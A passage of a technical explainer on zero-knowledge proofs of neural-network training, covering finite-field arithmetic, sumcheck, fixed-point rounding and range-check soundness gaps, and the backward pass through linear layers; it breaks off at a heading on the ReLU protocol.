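# Proving backpropagation and optimizer updates in finite-field arithmetic

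## What does a proof of one training step have to check?

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model's weights came from running a stated training procedure on a stated dataset, without revealing the weights or the data. The prover is the party that trained the model, and the verifier wants assurance without repeating the training. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early proof system for neural-network training, casts an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) motivates such proofs with the case of a fine-tuning customer who may suspect that the provider skipped part of the data or changed the settings. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that regulators who set thresholds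 on training compute currently rely on companies' own reports.

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues define the claim to be proved: the prover has a model M and a dataset D, each consistent with a published commitment, and M is the result of training on D with algorithm L. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the prover cannot change it later. For example, the company could publish a hash of its weight file mixed with a long random number. The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments and the specification of L, which includes the architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size.

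Such a proof needs completeness (an honest prover can always convince the verifier), soundness (the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability), and zero knowledge (the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement). Most practical systems are, strictly speaking, "arguments", which means that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power (Thaler, 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*).

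### The vocabulary of the proof system

The proof system works in a finite field, which is the integers from 0 to p−1 for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. If p = 17, for example, then 9 + 12 = 4, 5 × 7 = 1, and −3 is 14, since 14 + 3 = 0. Division in the field differs from the division that training needs. For instance, 7 divided by 5 is 15, because 5 × 15 = 75, which leaves remainder 7 modulo 17. The field also has no useful notion of size. Whether 14 counts as a large positive number or a small negative one is a convention, and addition and multiplication do not preserve the resulting order. Real systems use much larger primes, of about 256 bits where the commitments rest on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits in some newer designs, according to Xia and colleagues.

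A constraint is a polynomial equation over the field that the prover's values must satisfy. For example, b(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and z − (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = 0 forces z to be the dot product of two short vectors. The witness is the set of private values that satisfies the constraints. If the public statement is "35 is a product of two integers greater than 1", a witness is the pair 5 and 7. For a training step, the witness contains the weights, activations, gradients and auxiliary values such as remainders, so it can be large. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model for which the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, even though the step trains only small added matrices. The prover can run on one 80-gigabyte GPU because it handles the layers one at a time.

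Checking every constraint separately would take the verifier as much computation as the training. The main way to avoid this is sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point. For example, the prover might claim that the dot product of (2, 3) and (4, 5), which is the sum 2·4 + 3·5, equals 23.

1. Both parties read each vector as a straight line through its entries. The first is a(x) = 2 + x, which gives 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, and the second is b(x) = 4 + x.
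2. The prover sends the polynomial g(x) = a(x)b(x) = 8 + 6x + x².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, picks a random field element, say 10, and computes g(10) = 168.
4. What remains is the claim that a(10)b(10) = 168. The prover opens the commitments to the two vectors at that point, giving 12 and 14, and the product is right.

A prover who claimed 24 would have to send a different quadratic in the second step. Two different quadratics agree in at most two points, so checking a random point from a field of 2²⁵⁶ elements will almost certainly reveal the false claim. With longer vectors, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for fine-tuning language models now called VeriLoRA, uses the protocol for every matrix product. In practice the prover usually replaces the verifier's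 random choices with the output of a hash function, which turns the exchange into a single message.

A finite field has no notion of size, so the proof uses range checks to show that a committed field element is an integer within stated bounds. To show that a value lies between 0 and 15, the prover can supply four field elements, prove that each element b is 0 or 1 by showing that b(b − 1) = 0, and prove that their sum, weighted by 8, 4, 2 and 1, equals the value. For 13, the bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, since 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13.

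A lookup is a proof that a value, or an input-output pair, appears in a fixed public table. A table for ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers by zero, contains pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The prover shows that each pair in the witness is one of them. The version in Liao and colleagues rests on an identity between two sums of fractions. If the private values are s₁, s₂, … and the table entries are t₁, t₂, …, the prover commits to a count mⱼ of how often each entry occurs and then proves, at a random β chosen by the verifier,

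Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

If a value is missing from the table, the left side has a fraction with no matching fraction on the right, so the two sides agree only for rare values of β.

### The operations of one training step

The real numbers used in training must first be converted to integers. Fixed point stores a real number x as the integer nearest to x times a scale factor S. Sun and colleagues use S = 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 655. One unit represents 1/S, the smallest step the format can store. Multiplying two such integers gives a result at scale S², so the prover has to divide by S and round to return to scale S. Garg and colleagues note that this rescaling is needed after each multiplication.

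In a fully connected network with n layers, the matrix A₀ holds a batch of training examples, Y holds the target outputs, and Wₗ holds the weights of layer l. The notation dX means the gradient of the loss with respect to X. In the forward pass, layer l multiplies its input by Wₗ to get Zₗ, and every layer except the last applies the activation function to Zₗ to get Aₗ. The loss function compares the final output with Y, and its gradient starts the backward pass. In that pass, each layer computes two products. One gives dWₗ, and the other gives the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below multiplies by the derivative of its activation function. The optimizer then uses dWₗ to update Wₗ.

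The table follows Sun and colleagues' list for ReLU and square loss and adds the common alternatives. "Arithmetic" means additions and multiplications only.

| Operation | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forward product | Zₗ = Aₗ₋₁Wₗ | Arithmetic |
| ReLU activation | Aₗ = max(Zₗ, 0) | Comparison |
| Gradient of square loss | dZₙ = Zₙ − Y | Arithmetic |
| Gradient of softmax with cross-entropy | dZₙ = softmax(Zₙ) − Y | Exponential, division |
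| Backward product for the weights | dWₗ = Aₗ₋₁ᵀ dZₗ | Arithmetic |
| Backward product for the layer below | dAₗ₋₁ = dZₗ Wₗᵀ | Arithmetic |
| ReLU gradient | dZₗ = dAₗ where Zₗ > 0, otherwise 0 | Comparison, then a product |
| Gradient descent update | Wₗ ← Wₗ − η dWₗ | Arithmetic |
| Momentum update | m ← βm + dWₗ, then Wₗ ← Wₗ − ηm | Arithmetic |
| Adam update | Wₗ ← Wₗ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | Square root, division |
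| Rescaling after products | x ← round(x/S) | Rounding |

Here η is the learning rate. In the Adam row, m̂ and v̂ are bias-corrected running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. The last row applies to nearly all the others. Even a step with square loss and plain gradient descent, whose formulas look almost entirely arithmetic, requires many roundings in fixed point.

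Operations such as comparison and rounding are called "non-arithmetic" because computing them as polynomials is impractical. Every function on a finite field equals some polynomial, but for these operations the degree can be close to p, and nobody can work with a polynomial of degree 2²⁵⁶. The prover therefore supplies the result as part of the witness and justifies it with range checks or lookups. Some earlier systems avoided this by training with a squaring function instead of ReLU. Sun and colleagues object that such networks depart from standard practice, which leaves their usefulness in doubt.

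Multiplications far outnumber comparisons. Sun and colleagues' main test network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, which makes about 10.5 million weights. With a batch of 64 examples, the forward products take about 670 million multiplications, while ReLU takes about 524,000 comparisons. But sumcheck verifies a whole matrix product at once, while each comparison needs its own bits or table entry.

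A network with a single weight shows what the witness contains. Suppose the input is 0.5, the weight 0.75, the target 1 and the learning rate 0.25. Multiplying by S = 16 turns these into the integers 8, 12, 16 and 4.

- Forward product: 8 × 12 = 96, which rescales to 6.
- Loss gradient: 6 − 16 = −10.
- Weight gradient: 8 × (−10) = −80, which rescales to −5.
- Update: 4 × (−5) = −20, which rescales to −1 with a remainder of −4. The new weight is 12 + 1 = 13, or 0.8125.

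Exact arithmetic on the same numbers gives 0.828125. The proof system would accept only 13 as the new weight, so it would reject even 12 and 14.

### What training adds to a forward pass

Proof systems for inference, where a fixed model answers a query, already handle the first two rows of the table. The backward pass adds fewer new operations than one might expect, and the harder additions lie elsewhere. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) observes that the backward pass often has the same structure as the forward pass. The backward pass of a convolution, for instance, is itself a convolution. A network with n layers needs n products for inference and 3n − 1 for a training step, rather than 3n, because the gradient of the input data isn't needed.

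Gradients span a much wider range of sizes than activations. Floating point can represent this range because each number has its own exponent, but fixed point uses the same unit for every number. At S = 2¹⁶, a weight of 0.5 is 32,768 units, while a gradient of 0.00001 is about two thirds of a unit and rounds to zero after multiplication by a learning rate of 0.01. This is why Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could not simply extend an earlier inference system that used 8-bit integers and rounded down. A larger S helps, but it also makes their lookup tables larger.

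Training also changes the weights. In inference, the prover commits to them once and reuses the commitment for every query. In training, each step produces new weights, which must be the old weights of the next step. Sun and colleagues have the prover commit to the old weights, the new weights and the gradients, so that proofs of many steps can be batched. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) chains the steps instead. After each iteration, the prover publishes a commitment to the current model and a short proof that covers the whole run so far, and the number of iterations doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

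Momentum and Adam carry running averages from one step to the next, and this optimizer state needs the same treatment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes Adam's two averages in the trace that the prover must know. With momentum, the new weights depend on the running average m, so a prover who could swap in a different m between two steps could move the weights to almost any chosen values while still satisfying the update equation at every step.

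A separate check has to show that each batch comes from the committed dataset. The order of the examples also matters, because a trainer who picks it freely can use it to plant hidden behaviour. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer commits to every example first and then takes the order from a public source of randomness.

A rounding error in inference affects one answer, but a rounding error in a weight carries into every later training step, so the difference from a floating-point run (the drift) can grow over a long run. The chance of a successful cheat also adds up over the proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run of millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security, so a target of 100 bits requires components with more than 125.

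### The statement that the proof establishes

Let θₜ be all the weights after t steps, sₜ the optimizer state and Bₜ the batch. A proof of a run of k steps establishes that the prover knows a dataset matching the data commitment, and a sequence of weights and states starting from the declared initialization, such that

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Step(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ) for t = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

and that θₖ matches the weight commitment. Step is a program on integers. Its definition includes the architecture, the loss and the learning rate, but also the scale factor, the rounding rule, the permitted ranges and the contents of the lookup tables. Rounding down instead of to the nearest integer makes it a different program, generally with different final weights.

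The proof shows how the weights were computed, but not that the training data is trustworthy or that the model performs well. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoned training examples among the attacks that their protocol does not stop. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses performance more directly by proving that a committed model reaches a given loss on test sequences that an auditor chooses after the commitment. Its proof omits the backward pass and the optimizer, so it takes much less computation, but it cannot show which data or procedure produced the model.

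Step also differs from the program that AI companies normally run. Their processors train in floating-point formats such as BF16 (16 bits per number) and FP32 (32 bits), where the order of the terms can change a sum. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Order doesn't affect sums in a finite field. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that existing systems verify a different computation from the one the hardware performed. They find this acceptable for inference but not for training, where they think the point is to prove that a particular sequence of processor operations took place.

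## How is rounding expressed in a finite field?

To round a number, the prover supplies the rounded result and a remainder. It then proves that both lie in the right ranges and satisfy the long-division equation, number = divisor × rounded result + remainder. But equations in a finite field hold only modulo p, so range checks that look sufficient can still let a dishonest prover choose among several results.

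### Fixed-point numbers as field elements

A negative integer −a becomes the field element p − a, so the proof system needs a convention for which elements count as negative. One common choice is those above (p − 1)/2, the middle of the field. *Bionetta* (2025), which describes a system for proving neural-network inference on a user's own device, sets the threshold at 2ⁿ⁻¹ for an n-bit prime p, so the top bit gives the sign.

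Its worked example multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 in the field with p = 9,967, at scale factor S = 32.

- 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, which rounds to 6.
- −0.3 × 32 = −9.6, which rounds to −10 and becomes 9,957.
- 6 × 9,957 = 59,742, which leaves 9,907 modulo 9,967.
- 9,907 is above the threshold of 8,192, so it stands for −60.

The product has scale 32² = 1,024, so −60 represents −60/1,024, or about −0.059, close to the exact answer of −0.06. Reading −60 at scale 32 would give −1.875.

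Without rescaling, a chain of multiplications soon exceeds the field's range. At S = 2¹⁶, the product of 16 numbers near 1 has about 256 bits, which is as much as the larger fields hold. In a smaller field with p = 2³¹ − 1, even one multiplication can overflow, because the largest product of two signed 16-bit integers is 2³⁰, just outside the positive half of the field. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (Chen, Cheon and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of nested multiplications in training a deep network at hundreds of thousands.

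Moving a number to a larger scale takes only a multiplication. For example, to add a bias at scale S to a product at scale S², the program multiplies the bias by S. Moving back down from S² to S requires rounding.

### Why field operations cannot round

Field division matches ordinary division only when the ordinary quotient is a whole number, so it cannot replace rounding. With p = 97, 8 divided by 4 is 2 either way. But 7 divided by 4 is 26 in the field, since 4 × 26 = 104 = 97 + 7, while the ordinary quotient is 1.75.

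A polynomial f over the integers modulo 97 that satisfies f(x) = ⌊x/4⌋ for every x from 0 to 96, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, must have degree at least 73. The proof counts the roots of f(x + 1) − f(x). As x runs from 0 to 95, this difference is 1 for the 24 values where x + 1 is a multiple of 4, and 0 for the other 72. A non-zero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so the difference has degree at least 72. Taking differences lowers the degree by at least one, so f has degree at least 73.

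The same count works for any divisor c and any M consecutive inputs, and gives a degree of roughly M(1 − 1/c). Restricting the inputs to 32 bits therefore doesn't help much, because at c = 2¹⁶ the degree would still be about 4.3 billion.

### Division with a remainder

To divide a by c and round down, the prover supplies a quotient b and a remainder r that satisfy

a = bc + r, with 0 ≤ r < c.

Over the ordinary integers, exactly one pair (b, r) meets these conditions. For a = 7 and c = 4, it is b = 1 and r = 3. The bound on r makes the pair unique, because without it b = 0 and r = 7 would also satisfy the equation.

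The nearest integer to 7/4 is 2, not 1. Rounding to the nearest integer is the same as adding one half and then rounding down, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use this in ZkAudit, their system for proving training. Since ⌊a/c + 1/2⌋ = ⌊(2a + c)/2c⌋, the rounded quotient satisfies

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 4, the left side is 18, and 18 = 8 × 2 + 2. The quotient is 2, which is 7/4 = 1.75 rounded to the nearest integer.

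Rescaling divides by the public scale factor S, which is nearly always even. S/2 is then an integer, so a + S/2 = bS + r with 0 ≤ r < S gives the same result without doubling. In the one-weight network described earlier, the update of −20 at S = 16 becomes −20 + 8 = −12 = 16 × (−1) + 4, so it rescales to −1. The doubled equation is useful when the divisor c can be odd or secret, as in Adam's division.

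Both formulas round ties upward, so 1.5 becomes 2 and −1.5 becomes −1. Floating-point hardware normally rounds ties to the even neighbour, which turns −1.5 into −2. Rules for rounding down can also differ on negative numbers. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026), a system for proving the training of gradient-boosted decision trees, divides the absolute values and then restores the sign. This turns −7/4 into −1, whereas ⌊−7/4⌋ is −2. Any of these rules works as long as the prover and verifier use the same one.

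### Wraparound

The uniqueness of b and r holds for integers. In the field with p = 97, the constraint 4b + r = 7 has a solution for every remainder from 0 to 3:

| r | b | 4b + r as an integer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | 26 | 104 = 97 + 7 |
| 1 | 50 | 201 = 2 × 97 + 7 |
| 2 | 74 | 298 = 3 × 97 + 7 |

The false quotient 26 is the field quotient found above, and a range check on b may not exclude it. If the proof only shows that b is below 32, 26 passes, because 4b + r can reach 4 × 31 + 3 = 127, which is more than p.

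Such solutions are impossible if Bc ≤ p, where a lies between 0 and p − 1, b between 0 and B − 1, and r between 0 and c − 1. The largest possible value of bc + r is (B − 1)c + (c − 1) = Bc − 1, so a and bc + r are both integers from 0 to p − 1. Two such integers that agree modulo p are equal, so b must be the true quotient. For p = 97 and c = 4, B can be at most 24. A four-bit check, which shows that b is below 16, is therefore safe, though it limits a to at most 63. For signed numbers, adding kc to a and k to b for a large enough k makes both non-negative, and the same condition then applies to the shifted values.

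The left side of the doubled equation can also wrap around modulo p. With p = 97, a = 49 and c = 4, the left side is 2 × 49 + 4 = 102, which is 5 modulo 97, so b = 0 and r = 5 pass even though 49/4 rounds to 12. The proof therefore has to establish that 2a + c and 2cb + r are both below p. Often a needs no separate range check, because it is a product of numbers that have their own range checks.

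The condition is easy to meet in a 256-bit field, because a 32-bit quotient times a scale factor of 2¹⁶ takes up only 48 bits. In a 31-bit field, the same scale factor leaves room for only about 2¹⁵ quotients. These cover an interval of width 0.5, such as −0.25 to 0.25, which is too narrow for most of the numbers in training. A system over such a field must use a smaller scale factor or split each number into several field elements.

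Melissaris and colleagues treat wraparound as an attack and find that earlier proofs of training were vulnerable to it. Their own division proof sets upper limits on the quotient and the divisor, and the product of these limits is less than p/2, which satisfies the condition above. The version in their main text is slightly too loose because it allows b to be any integer from 0 to ⌊p/c⌋ inclusive. With p = 97 and c = 4, it permits b = 24 and r = 3. Since 4 × 24 + 3 = 99 ≡ 2 (mod 97), the proof would accept these as the quotient and remainder of 2 divided by 4.

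Sign tests have the same weakness. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the number made of 61 binary ones equals p, which is zero in the field. A prover could therefore present zero as a negative number, one whose top bit is 1. *ZKBoost* prevents this by adding a flag that shows whether the number is zero and a constraint that zero can't be negative. This takes two extra committed values and three multiplications per comparison, which is less work than an earlier safeguard that doubled the work.

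### An off-by-one error in a range check

A false witness can also pass when a strict inequality is checked incorrectly. To enforce r < c in the equation a = bc + r, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require b, c, r and c − r all to lie between 0 and 2ᴺ − 1. They describe the check on c − r as equivalent to c > r, but it also allows c = r. For a = 8 and c = 4, the correct witness is b = 2 and r = 0, but b = 1 and r = 4 also satisfies the equation and passes the check, since c − r = 0. Whenever c divides a exactly, the prover can use either the correct quotient or the one below it.

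The corresponding check for rounded division, on 2c − r, allows r = 2c, which only affects exact ties. For a = 6 and c = 4, the left side is 16, which equals both 8 × 2 + 0 and 8 × 1 + 8, so the prover can round 1.5 either way. The error is one unit. At a scale factor of 2¹⁵, a tie should occur about once in 32,768 rescalings if remainders are evenly spread. A run with a billion rescalings would then contain about 30,000 such choices, and the proof would no longer determine a single set of final weights.

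The printed list of checks for rounded division also leaves out the lower bound on r, which is a more serious gap. With a = 7, c = 4 and N = 3, the false quotient b = 7 gives r = 18 − 56 = −38, and 2c − r = 46 is within the permitted range of 0 to 63. Every quotient from 2 to 7 passes. The text around the list states that 0 ≤ r < 2c, so the omission may be only in the write-up.

The proof closes both gaps if it shows that r and 2c − 1 − r lie between 0 and 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1. For rounding down, the pair is r and c − 1 − r. Since 2c is below 2ᴺ⁺¹, a table with 2ᴺ⁺¹ entries is enough for the rounded version, whereas the paper specifies 2²ᴺ entries. When the divisor is the public constant S, a single lookup of r in a table of the numbers from 0 to S − 1 replaces both checks.

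Some looseness can also be deliberate, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. It uses range proofs to rule out overflow, but its verifier accepts each coordinate of a result anywhere within a tolerance that includes the accumulated fixed-point error. This is simpler than fixing every remainder, but it lets the prover pick any value within that range, so the verifier also has to trust the tolerance.

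### Three ways to prove the rounding

With bit decomposition, the prover splits a number into bits and divides it by a power of two by dropping the lowest ones. The same decomposition proves both the ranges and the quotient. For a 48-bit number at scale 2³², dropping the lowest 16 bits leaves a 32-bit result at scale 2¹⁶. The total number of bits must be small enough to prevent wraparound. With p = 97 and seven bits, 7 can appear as 0000111 or, since 104 equals 7 in the field, as 1101000. Dropping the lowest two bits of the second form gives 11010, which is 26, instead of the correct quotient, 1.

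**Lookup tables.** One lookup in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535 replaces 16 single-bit constraints. The table grows with the range it covers, so systems split large numbers into pieces. Larger pieces need fewer lookups but a bigger table. Melissaris and colleagues split a number into groups of d bits and look up each group in a table of 2ᵈ entries. In their 61-bit field, 12-bit groups would take five lookups in a table of 4,096 entries, plus one sign bit. ezkl, a widely used framework for proving inference, splits each number that it rescales into digits in base 16,384 and sends them all to one shared range check. zkml, another widely used framework, uses a single division with a remainder and repeats the range checks wherever it needs them.

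**A ring with digits.** Chen and colleagues took a different route and replaced the field with the integers modulo qᵉ, for a small prime q. Such an integer has e digits in base q, and rounding down means removing the lowest digit. In this ring, unlike in a field, a polynomial of fairly low degree can do that. It turns x into x − (x mod q), and its degree is at most (e − 1)(q − 1) + 1. For two digits, the polynomial is

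−x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − q + 1).

Exactly one of these q consecutive factors is a multiple of q, namely x − (x mod q). The other factors leave the remainders 1 to q − 1 in some order, so their product is −1 modulo q by Wilson's theorem. The minus sign in front cancels this −1, so the whole expression equals x − (x mod q) modulo q². For example, q = 3 and x = 7 give −7 × 6 × 5 = −210, which is 6 modulo 9. Dividing by 3 gives 2, which equals ⌊7/3⌋.

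The prover needs no remainder for this, but the method can require high-degree polynomials and a large modulus. For rounding by 16 bits with q = 65,537 and seven digits, the degree can reach 393,217. The paper reduces it by using two digits in base 271 instead of one in base 65,537. Each rounding also uses up digits, because dividing by q leaves a result known only modulo qᵉ⁻¹. The required modulus therefore grows with the number of successive roundings. At 16 bits per rounding, a chain of hundreds of thousands of multiplications would need a modulus of more than a million bits, unless the prover periodically started afresh.

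The ring also weakens sumcheck, because the verifier has to draw its random points from a set in which the difference of any two distinct elements has an inverse. That set has only q elements, not qᵉ. Chen and colleagues enlarged it by working with polynomials over the ring, which makes each multiplication require more computation.

The paper's main experiment, run on a laptop, repeatedly squared a 128 × 128 matrix with 16 bits after the binary point. At a depth of 12 squarings, the proof for one matrix product took 3 minutes with rounding and, by extrapolation, would take 2.5 hours without it. Without rounding, the numbers double in length at every squaring, so this depth needs a prime of 86,243 bits. At a depth of six, the method without rounding could still be faster. The soundness error was 2⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000, which four parallel runs would reduce to 2⁻⁵⁶.

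The 2019 experiment gave good evidence that proofs of long computations have to round. It did not compare the ring with the supplied remainder and range checks that ZkAudit and *ZKBoost* use.

### How much the rounding rule matters

Rounding down saves little work compared with rounding to the nearest integer, and it introduces a bias. If remainders are evenly spread, rounding down makes each result about half a unit too small on average, so a sum of 1,000 results would be about 500 units too low. With rounding to the nearest integer, errors in both directions mostly cancel, and the typical error of the same sum is about 9 units.

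Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the effect on three sizes of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The figures are top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

| Model (width, image size) | Rounding down | Rounding to nearest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
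| 0.35, 96 pixels | 59.1% | 70.4% | 11.3 |
| 0.5, 224 pixels | 75.7% | 86.3% | 10.6 |
| 0.75, 192 pixels | 79.2% | 88.8% | 9.6 |

These are large differences for a change of one constraint, but they concern only the forward pass, because the models came from an earlier paper on proving inference. The authors infer that a model with lower ImageNet accuracy would also be a worse starting point for fine-tuning, and they used rounded division in all their further experiments. The bias could well do more damage in training, where a weight carries its error into the next step, but they did not test this by training the same model under both rules.

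### Different formats for different operations

A single scale factor for the whole computation is simple but wasteful, since some operations need a wide range and others need fine steps. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, a system for proving language-model inference, uses three 16-bit formats:

- The values passed between layers lie between −1 and 1, in steps of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003.
- The inputs to softmax lie between −8 and 8, in steps of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.
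- The sums of squares for normalisation lie between 0 and 64, in steps of 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002.

Each change of format requires a multiplication by a power of two and a range check, so these changes add back some of the work that the formats are meant to save.

In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found that across nine language models, rounding activations coarsely reduced accuracy much more than rounding weights coarsely. In several large models, the main problem was the lookup table for the inverse square root in RMSNorm, which divides a layer's values by their root mean square. Enlarging that table alone restored these models to nearly their original quality.

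In their measurements, however, using fewer bits or smaller tables did not reduce proving time proportionally. Using fixed point instead of floating point still saves time, as Yoon and colleagues estimate that simulating floating-point arithmetic inside the proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

Both studies cover only inference, and one of their assumptions is harder to satisfy in training. Yoon and colleagues require the scale factors and tables to be fixed before the proof begins, because deriving new ones from the data takes considerably more computation. For a trained model, a few sample inputs show what range each operation needs. In training, gradient sizes change as the model learns, so a format chosen at the start has to leave room for values that have not yet appeared.

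### Removing range checks safely

Range checks make up a large part of these proofs, and some are redundant. If one layer's proof shows that a value is below 1,000, a later check that it is below 5,000 is unnecessary. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds such checks and removes one only if the remaining constraints still imply it.

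Sometimes either of two checks can be removed, but not both. In one example, the constraint is x + y = 10, and range checks require x and y to each lie between 0 and 10. Either check follows from the other and the equation, but removing both makes x = −5 and y = 15 a valid witness. The tool therefore records how it derived each fact and rejects a removal whose justification depends on a check it has already removed.

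Because of wraparound, bounds on a and r don't imply a bound on b in the field, as they would over the integers. In the division of 7 by 4, the separate check on b is therefore needed to exclude 26. Xue and colleagues accept a conclusion about integers only where the calculation behind it can't leave the range from −(p − 1)/2 to (p − 1)/2, a rule that requires keeping the check on b.

On 13 circuits for seven kinds of neural network, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and up to 48.7%. Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and by up to 72.8%. The two reductions often differed for the same network, because proving time in these systems depends more on the number of table columns and distinct lookups than on the number of constraints. Removing 24.9% of the constraints cut proving time by 72.8% for a small language model compiled with ezkl, while removing 22.8% cut it by only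 4.1% for MobileNet v2. All of the circuits were for inference. A training step repeats the same kinds of rescaling in its backward pass, so it probably contains similar redundancy, but it is still an open question how much of it the tool could remove.

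## How is the backward pass through linear layers and ReLU proved?

A linear layer's backward pass consists of two matrix products, which sumcheck verifies in the same way as the forward product. ReLU's backward pass needs one bit per neuron and example to determine whether the gradient passes. The prover already supplies this bit in the forward pass, as the sign of the neuron's input. ReLU has no derivative when the input is exactly zero, so that case still has to be settled.

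### Linear layers and convolutions

In the forward product Z = AW, the value of neuron j on example i is Z(i, j), the sum over k of A(i, k)W(k, j). The weight W(k, j) affects the loss through every example in the batch, so its gradient is the sum over i of A(i, k)dZ(i, j), which is entry (k, j) of Aᵀ dZ. The activation A(i, k) affects every neuron of the layer, so its gradient is the sum over j of dZ(i, j)W(k, j), which is entry (i, k) of dZ Wᵀ.

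Where the transposes go depends on how the program stores W. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, gives W one row per output neuron, so the weight gradient is dZᵀA. Sun and colleagues give W one row per input but still print the weight gradient as dZᵀA, which is the transpose of the correct matrix and probably a slip in notation. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the two matrices have the same shape, so a program that followed the printed formula would run without an error, and a verifier checking that formula would accept the wrong weights.

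A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across its input. With inputs x₀ to x₃ and a kernel (k₀, k₁), the outputs are zᵢ = k₀xᵢ + k₁xᵢ₊₁ for i = 0, 1 and 2. Both gradients are convolutions too:

- dk₀ = dz₀x₀ + dz₁x₁ + dz₂x₂ and dk₁ = dz₀x₁ + dz₁x₂ + dz₂x₃. Here the output gradient slides across the input.
- dx₀ = k₀dz₀, dx₁ = k₁dz₀ + k₀dz₁, dx₂ = k₁dz₁ + k₀dz₂ and dx₃ = k₁dz₂. Here the reversed kernel slides across the output gradient, with a zero added at each end.

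A proof system that can prove the forward convolution can therefore also prove the backward pass, given different inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use this approach. Sun and colleagues refer to a specialised convolution sumcheck from *zkCNN* (2021), a system for proving the predictions of image classifiers, but their experiments use only fully connected layers.

### Reducing a matrix product to one dot product

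The matrix-product protocol comes from Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). It extends each matrix to a polynomial that passes through all the entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, the polynomial is

M(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)M₀₀ + (1 − u)v M₀₁ + u(1 − v)M₁₀ + uv M₁₁.

Setting u and v to 0 or 1 gives back the entries, and any other values give a weighted mixture of them. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so 1,024 rows take ten variables. In this notation, Z = AW implies

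Z(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k)W(k, v)

for all field elements u and v, because u only mixes the rows of A and v only mixes the columns of W. The verifier picks u and v at random, and the claim about the whole matrix becomes a claim about one dot product.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product Z = AW has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the verifier picks u = 3 and v = 2, the rows of Z get the weights −2 and 3, and the columns get −1 and 2.

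- The mixture of A's rows is −2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (7, 8).
- The mixture of W's columns is −1·(5, 7) + 2·(6, 8) = (7, 9).
- Their dot product is 49 + 72 = 121.
- The same mixture of Z's entries is −2·(−19 + 44) + 3·(−43 + 100) = 121.

If the prover changed the entry 50 to 51, the last figure would be 127 instead of 121. The standard sumcheck for dot products then reduces the claim of 121 to claims about one value of A and one value of W, which the prover proves against the commitments. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, forming the two mixtures takes about two million multiplications, while computing the product takes about a billion.

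Transposing a matrix only swaps the arguments of its polynomial, so the backward products need no new commitments to Aᵀ or Wᵀ. The table gives all three sums for a layer between two hidden layers of Sun and colleagues' test network.

| Product | Identity to prove | The sum runs over | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Z(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k)W(k, v) | 1,024 inputs | 10 |
| Weight gradient | dW(u, v) = Σᵢ A(i, u)dZ(i, v) | 64 examples | 6 |
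| Input gradient | dA(u, v) = Σⱼ dZ(u, j)W(v, j) | 1,024 outputs | 10 |

Transposes are harder to handle in other kinds of cryptography. *NOMAI* (2026) describes a system in which several parties train a model on data that none of them can see. Its matrix packing layout suits the forward product and the input gradient, but the entries are misaligned for the weight gradient, so the system has to use rotated copies of one matrix, which adds computation.

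### The ReLU protocol of zkDL

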